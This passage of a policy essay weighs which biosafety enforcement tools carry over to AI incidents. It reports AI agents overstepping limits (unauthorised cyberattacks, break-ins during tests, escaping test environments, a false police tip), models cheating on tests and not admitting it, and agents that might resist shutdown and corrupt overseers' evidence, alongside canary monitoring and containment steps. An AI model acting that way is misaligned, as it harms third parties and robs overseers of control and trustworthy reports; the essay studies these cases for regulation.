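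These conditions make even a short order enforceable. When the CDC told Texas A&M to stop work with *Brucella*, it was clear which organisms the order covered, and an inspector could verify compliance by checking particular rooms and freezers.

### What an AI incident lacks

One AI model can present several unrelated hazards. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and in Anthropic's tests it could also write exploit code equivalent to that in Amazon's report. The US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, citing national security. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, points out in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that Mythos 5 also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. These problems need different fixes: a check on web forms, controls on who uses a model, and better isolation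 of tests. An official list of dangerous models would have to state the danger each model poses, and an entry would be out of date as soon as somebody found another.

The danger also depends on what the model is connected to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out research, warns that an apparently safe model can become dangerous once it has unrestricted tools, purchasing systems or laboratory equipment. It proposes regulating the whole system, including the software, instruments, people and organisations around the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly divides responsibility among model developers, cloud providers, synthesis companies, laboratories, funders and others. The risk from a pathogen also depends partly on how it is used, since growing a large culture is riskier than testing one patient's sample. But moving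 a harmless bacterium to another room doesn't make it dangerous the way giving a model access to new tools can.

Copies of a model can run in many places at once. About 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's July tests, and halting one would have left the rest running. Once a developer publishes a model's files, copies may run on computers that no authority knows about. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that China's best models, most of which anyone can download, are only months behind America's. On that view, restricting one American model delays the spread of its abilities by a year at most.

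Harm from an AI agent may also leave no sign that the victim would recognise. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and two of the organisations reportedly did not know until Anthropic told them, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter. A security check may find nothing wrong either. Even a system with sound security can do damage by giving wrong answers, making dangerous choices or acting in ways nobody intended, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which describes a NIST workshop report.

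The closest equivalent to a blood test is a canary, a decoy such as a fake password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The federal guidance on control incidents suggests using canaries to detect agents outside their permitted limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The body produces antibodies without preparation, but someone has to plant a canary in advance where an agent is likely to go. Outsiders seldom have a reason to plant one for another company's test, yet about half of the incidents TechRadar describes reached an outside party.

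Developers have no tested method of decontamination. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* lists the steps the federal guidance recommends: disabling the passwords and keys the agent may have used, rebuilding the affected systems from verified copies, and searching for anything it left behind to get back in. A laboratory can test bleach against a known quantity of spores, but a developer doesn't know how many hidden ways in there were, so it can't be sure that its search found them all.

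Perez identifies a difference between AI and other hazards that affects every tool. A capable agent can work out how its operators would stop it and act to prevent that, whereas a train resists stopping only through its momentum. The agent can also corrupt the evidence its operators would use to decide whether to stop it. Volkswagen's cars cheated in emissions tests because the company's staff had programmed them to. Laboratory inspectors have always had to deal with people who hide things, but not with pathogens that do.

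### The tools one by one

| Tool | What it relies on | What could replace this for AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Listed agents in approved rooms | A register of developers and their test environments | Transfers if changed |
| Inventory | A stock that someone can count | Records of who and what has access | Does not transfer |
| Scoped suspension | A hazard that the regulator can separate from other work | A scope that the order itself defines | Transfers if changed |
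| Inspection | Faults that a visitor can see or measure | Access to logs and unannounced tests of the controls | Transfers if changed |
| Corrective action plan | Specific faults with repairs that someone can check | Nothing, if the fault is in the controls | Transfers |
| Penalty per violation | Separate acts that a court can count | A daily rate with a cap | Transfers if changed |
| Staged return | Work that can restart in parts | Stages based on an agent's access | Transfers |

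Registering frontier developers would be fairly simple, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Setting the threshold would be harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes several possible measures, including the cost of a model's computing power, its performance on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. The report recommends starting from the regulation's purpose. Counting users would suit a regulator worried about how many businesses depend on one model, but it would not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, because that model was unreleased.

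*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the firm rather than the model. The most advanced model is soon out of date, and developers now put a base model through large-scale further training, so it is hard to say which version a rule covers. Regulating the firm suits incident response because the firm outlasts the model that caused the incident. A useful register would list each developer, the environments where it tests agents and a named person with authority to stop them, like a laboratory's Responsible Official. It would not include people who run downloaded models.

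An inventory helps a laboratory notice theft because a stolen vial will be missing at the next count. Someone who steals model weights copies the file and leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. Bacteria also copy themselves, so laboratories count vials rather than cells, but an AI developer has no equivalent unit to count.

For AI, records of access are more useful than a count. Under the federal guidance, developers should watch any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. TechRadar's contributor suggests that organisations give every agent its own short-lived credential and record each agent's owner, access rights and underlying model. Investigators could then trace an unexpected action to the agent responsible and cancel its credential. A regulator should ask for these records but not treat a complete list as proof that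 nothing has escaped.

AI work has few natural divisions comparable to a laboratory's pathogens, scientists and rooms, so an order that stops only part of the work has to define that part. According to Clubic, the federal guidance advises developers to cut off the agent concerned automatically and, depending on the severity of the incident, to suspend training or tests of similar agents while they strengthen their protections. Which agents count as similar depends on what went wrong. If the fault was in the test environment, every agent in that environment counts, whatever model it uses.

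Select agent inspectors look for faults they can see or measure, such as an exhaust filter that has failed certification. A visitor to a data centre would see only rows of machines, so an AI inspector needs access to logs and permission to set off alarms without warning. The model may also react to being tested. Perez cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat and that none reliably acknowledged it. Inspectors should therefore focus on the company's controls. The National Law Review article reports that the guidance tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so inspectors should look for these first.

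Corrective action plans carry over most easily. A plan must list specific faults, checkable repairs and deadlines, and a developer can supply all of these for the controls around an agent. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance tells developers to confirm, before restarting agents, that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and the list of permitted network destinations all work. A regulator could copy these checks into a plan almost unchanged. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the years some laboratories have had, since a developer may replace its models several times in that period. A plan is less suitable for a fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to persist with impossible tasks, because nobody can inspect a tendency the way they can inspect a firewall.

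Penalties per violation work reasonably well for laboratories because many violations involve something distinct, such as a single shipment or unapproved person. AI agents can take thousands of actions in a few days, so legislators should set penalties for AI incidents by the day instead.

Staged return works for AI, whether the stages are groups of users, as with Mythos 5, or levels of access for an agent. Perez observes that laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of structured reopening. Under the federal guidance, work should resume only if the developer's senior leadership is satisfied with the risk level. That leaves the decision with people whose company loses money while work is stopped.

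### Four ways to define what an order stops

An order can suspend a named model, a capability, an activity or all of a developer's operations. A hypothetical incident shows how much the choice matters. A developer is testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks with its usual safeguards off. One agent finds a misconfigured service, reaches the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some passwords. The developer's engineers also use this model to write software. In addition, the developer sells an older model, is training a newer one and pays a contractor to run some of its tests.

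| What the order suspends | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The named model | The hacking tests of that model and its use by engineers | The newer model, which could escape through the same service |
| A capability, such as hacking without human help | Any model with that ability, including the older and newer ones if they have it | Agents that cause harm without hacking; models whose abilities nobody has measured |
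| An activity, such as running agents with reduced safeguards and a route to the internet | The hacking tests, and similar tests of the newer model | Agents with normal safeguards; routes to the internet that nobody has noticed |
| The whole developer | All training, internal use and sales | The contractor, unless the order names it; other developers with the same fault |

An order against a named model is the quickest to write, but it has to cover later versions too, because the developer could train the model for another week and argue that it is now a different one. Even then, the order would be too narrow, like the CDC's first order to Texas A&M, which covered only *Brucella*.

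An order defined by capability tracks the danger more closely and still covers a renamed model. However, somebody has to measure the capability before anyone knows whether the order applies, and the developer may dispute the result. In the Fable case, weaker models could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, so a broad definition would have covered much of the industry, including tools that defenders use to find flaws. A capability-based order could also miss an incident like the false police tip, because filling in a web form requires no dangerous ability.

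Suspending the activity fits the invented incident best, because the order applies to whichever model the developer tests next and doesn't affect customers or offline research. A ban on tests "with internet access" might not have stopped OpenAI's July tests, because the company had intended the test environment to contain the agents. It would be safer to ban running agents with reduced safeguards on any networked machine until an outside checker has confirmed the isolation. The order should describe what the agents can do rather than the purpose of the work, so that the developer can't avoid it by relabeling a test as ordinary engineering.

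An order against the whole developer leaves the fewest gaps inside the company but does the most damage. Customers lose services unrelated to the test. The company could also become less safe, because some of its monitors may be AI models that the order would stop too. Perez describes a similar problem in process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so they have to stop the equipment in sequence. An order this broad should let the developer keep monitoring, preserving evidence and making repairs, just as a suspended laboratory still has to care for its infected animals.

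In the first hours, an official could reasonably suspend the activity and order the developer to quarantine the weights of the model involved. It makes sense to extend the order to the whole developer if it can't show which agents were running and what they could reach. A laboratory that can't account for its stock poses the same problem, because nobody can tell which part of its work is safe. None of the four orders would cancel the stolen passwords, so a separate instruction must require the developer to tell the victim immediately which ones the agent copied.

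### The case for borrowing, and the alternatives

Proposals to borrow from biosafety predate the incidents of 2026. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) suggested that machine learning researchers look at biology's safety officers, training, building design and risk levels. It also cautioned that the existence of a practice in another field doesn't mean people there use it consistently or benefit from it.

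The forum post on the CDC's manual goes further and proposes AI versions of biology's four containment levels and its written risk summaries for known pathogens. It suggests that a pathogen's infectivity might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself. This is probably the weakest part of the analogy, because a model that sends a false tip to the police would score low on both self-copying and severity of harm, and so could end up in the lowest containment level. The post's argument about incentives is stronger. Laboratory staff can catch the disease they study, which gives a laboratory an obvious reason to be careful, whereas staff at an AI company are in less immediate danger. Its author concludes that guidelines for AI may need to be legally binding.

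Borelli compares the 2026 incidents to laboratory leaks and to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He says the government funded that research without adequate safeguards. The comparison is loose, and he admits that he is "not a science guy". But he also wants mandatory incident reports and federal attention to systems that companies use only internally, and the case for both does not depend on the comparison.

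Hatz collects the main objections to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that researchers often use the analogy in ways that do not require close similarity. They use it to find vocabulary, learn from policies that failed and make ambitious proposals respectable. An analogy can also make a bad proposal respectable.

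The critics' objections are most persuasive for tools that depend on the type of hazard, such as lists, inventories and containment levels. Some researchers in Hatz's review would control the supply of advanced chips, much as governments control fissile material. Chips can be counted, but the count measures only a developer's computing power, not what its agents are doing. The objections matter much less for tools aimed at the organisation, such as a list of repairs with deadlines, which works whether or not AI resembles a pathogen or nuclear material.

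Other approaches start from product law and liability. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) considers product safety rules, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, well suited to systems with a bounded impact whose failures can be traced to a specific malfunction. Liability has advantages for AI incidents because no official has to name the hazard in advance, courts already exist, and the money goes to the victim, whereas a civil penalty goes to the state. Hugging Face has its own logs and knows whose agents broke in, so it would be well placed to bring a claim.

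Few other victims are in that position. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could not have sued before the company told them about the break-ins. A near-miss has no victim to sue. An agent in an internal test is not on sale, so a victim might have to rely on general negligence law instead of product liability law. A judgment may also come years after somebody needed to stop the agents. Liability is a good way to compensate people after an incident, but an authority still needs the power to suspend the work.

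### Where biosafety itself falls short

AI regulators should not copy every part of biosafety oversight. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has run many research oversight schemes and delegated much of the work to committees that regulate their own institutions. NIH biosafety policy applies only to institutions that accept NIH grants, although the select agent rules apply to anyone who holds a listed agent.

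According to the paper, complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for the risks of AI trained on pathogen data. It recommends rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions, so that similar cases are treated similarly. The safety policies AI companies write for themselves have much the same weakness as a university's own committee, because in both cases the organisation decides how strictly to judge its own work.

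Some people work outside the biosafety system. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* says AI may increase the number of under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers handling dangerous materials outside standard protocols or at their margins. They may intend no harm, but a regulator can't suspend a laboratory it doesn't know about. Regulators have the same problem with people who run downloaded AI models at home.

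Biosafety enforcement is also secretive. Penalty notices don't name offenders, and names in suspension letters are blacked out. Hoefer argues that a collection of AI incident reports could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It could also help insurers judge which controls reduce risk and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Anonymous one-paragraph notices about laboratories are of little use for these purposes. AI regulators would do better to copy the NRC's public checklists.

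### Scarce expertise and conflicts of interest

All of these tools require officials who understand the hazard. Biosafety can draw on a large profession in universities, hospitals and public agencies, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and government agencies struggle to match their pay. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A regulator that has to hire a consultant after an incident will be too late to help contain it.

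Britain's AI Security Institute has experts who test frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports a disagreement over whether it should become the regulator. Opponents fear this would damage its scientific work with AI companies. The fear is reasonable, since a company will show fewer weaknesses to people who can suspend it. A government could keep the institute separate and give the regulator the right to call on its experts after a serious incident. The paper also favours principles that companies must meet, rather than detailed instructions. Such rules require less technical knowledge to write but probably more to enforce, because an official has to judge each company's method.

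Independent evaluators such as METR could supply some of the missing expertise, but they need a legal right of access that doesn't depend on the company's invitation. Regulating a handful of firms also risks regulatory capture, in which the regulator gradually comes to serve the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a central problem of regulating firms rather than models. Scarce expertise makes capture more likely because officials have to rely on the companies to explain their own systems.

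Governments have their own interests in AI, just as NIH does in the research it funds. The US government promotes American AI companies, buys their models and investigates their failures. Hoefer notes that Emil Michael, who is designing the federal process for reporting incidents, is the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Even if every official acts in good faith, a department that wants powerful models for its own use may be reluctant to stop work on them. It may also be too eager to act against a company it has quarrelled with, as the Pentagon had with Anthropic.

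Mint criticises the government because it seemed to make up its rules "on the fly" in the Fable case. The article argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate without micromanaging the process. That is a sensible division of labour, but it requires an agency independent and skilled enough to apply the level of risk they choose.

In 1974, Congress addressed a similar conflict in nuclear power by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An independent AI regulator would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would have to compete with companies and existing agencies for the same few experts. Until a government can staff one, it could let one department order a suspension and have another body, with its own technical advisers, decide whether to lift it.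 Both should publish their reasons.
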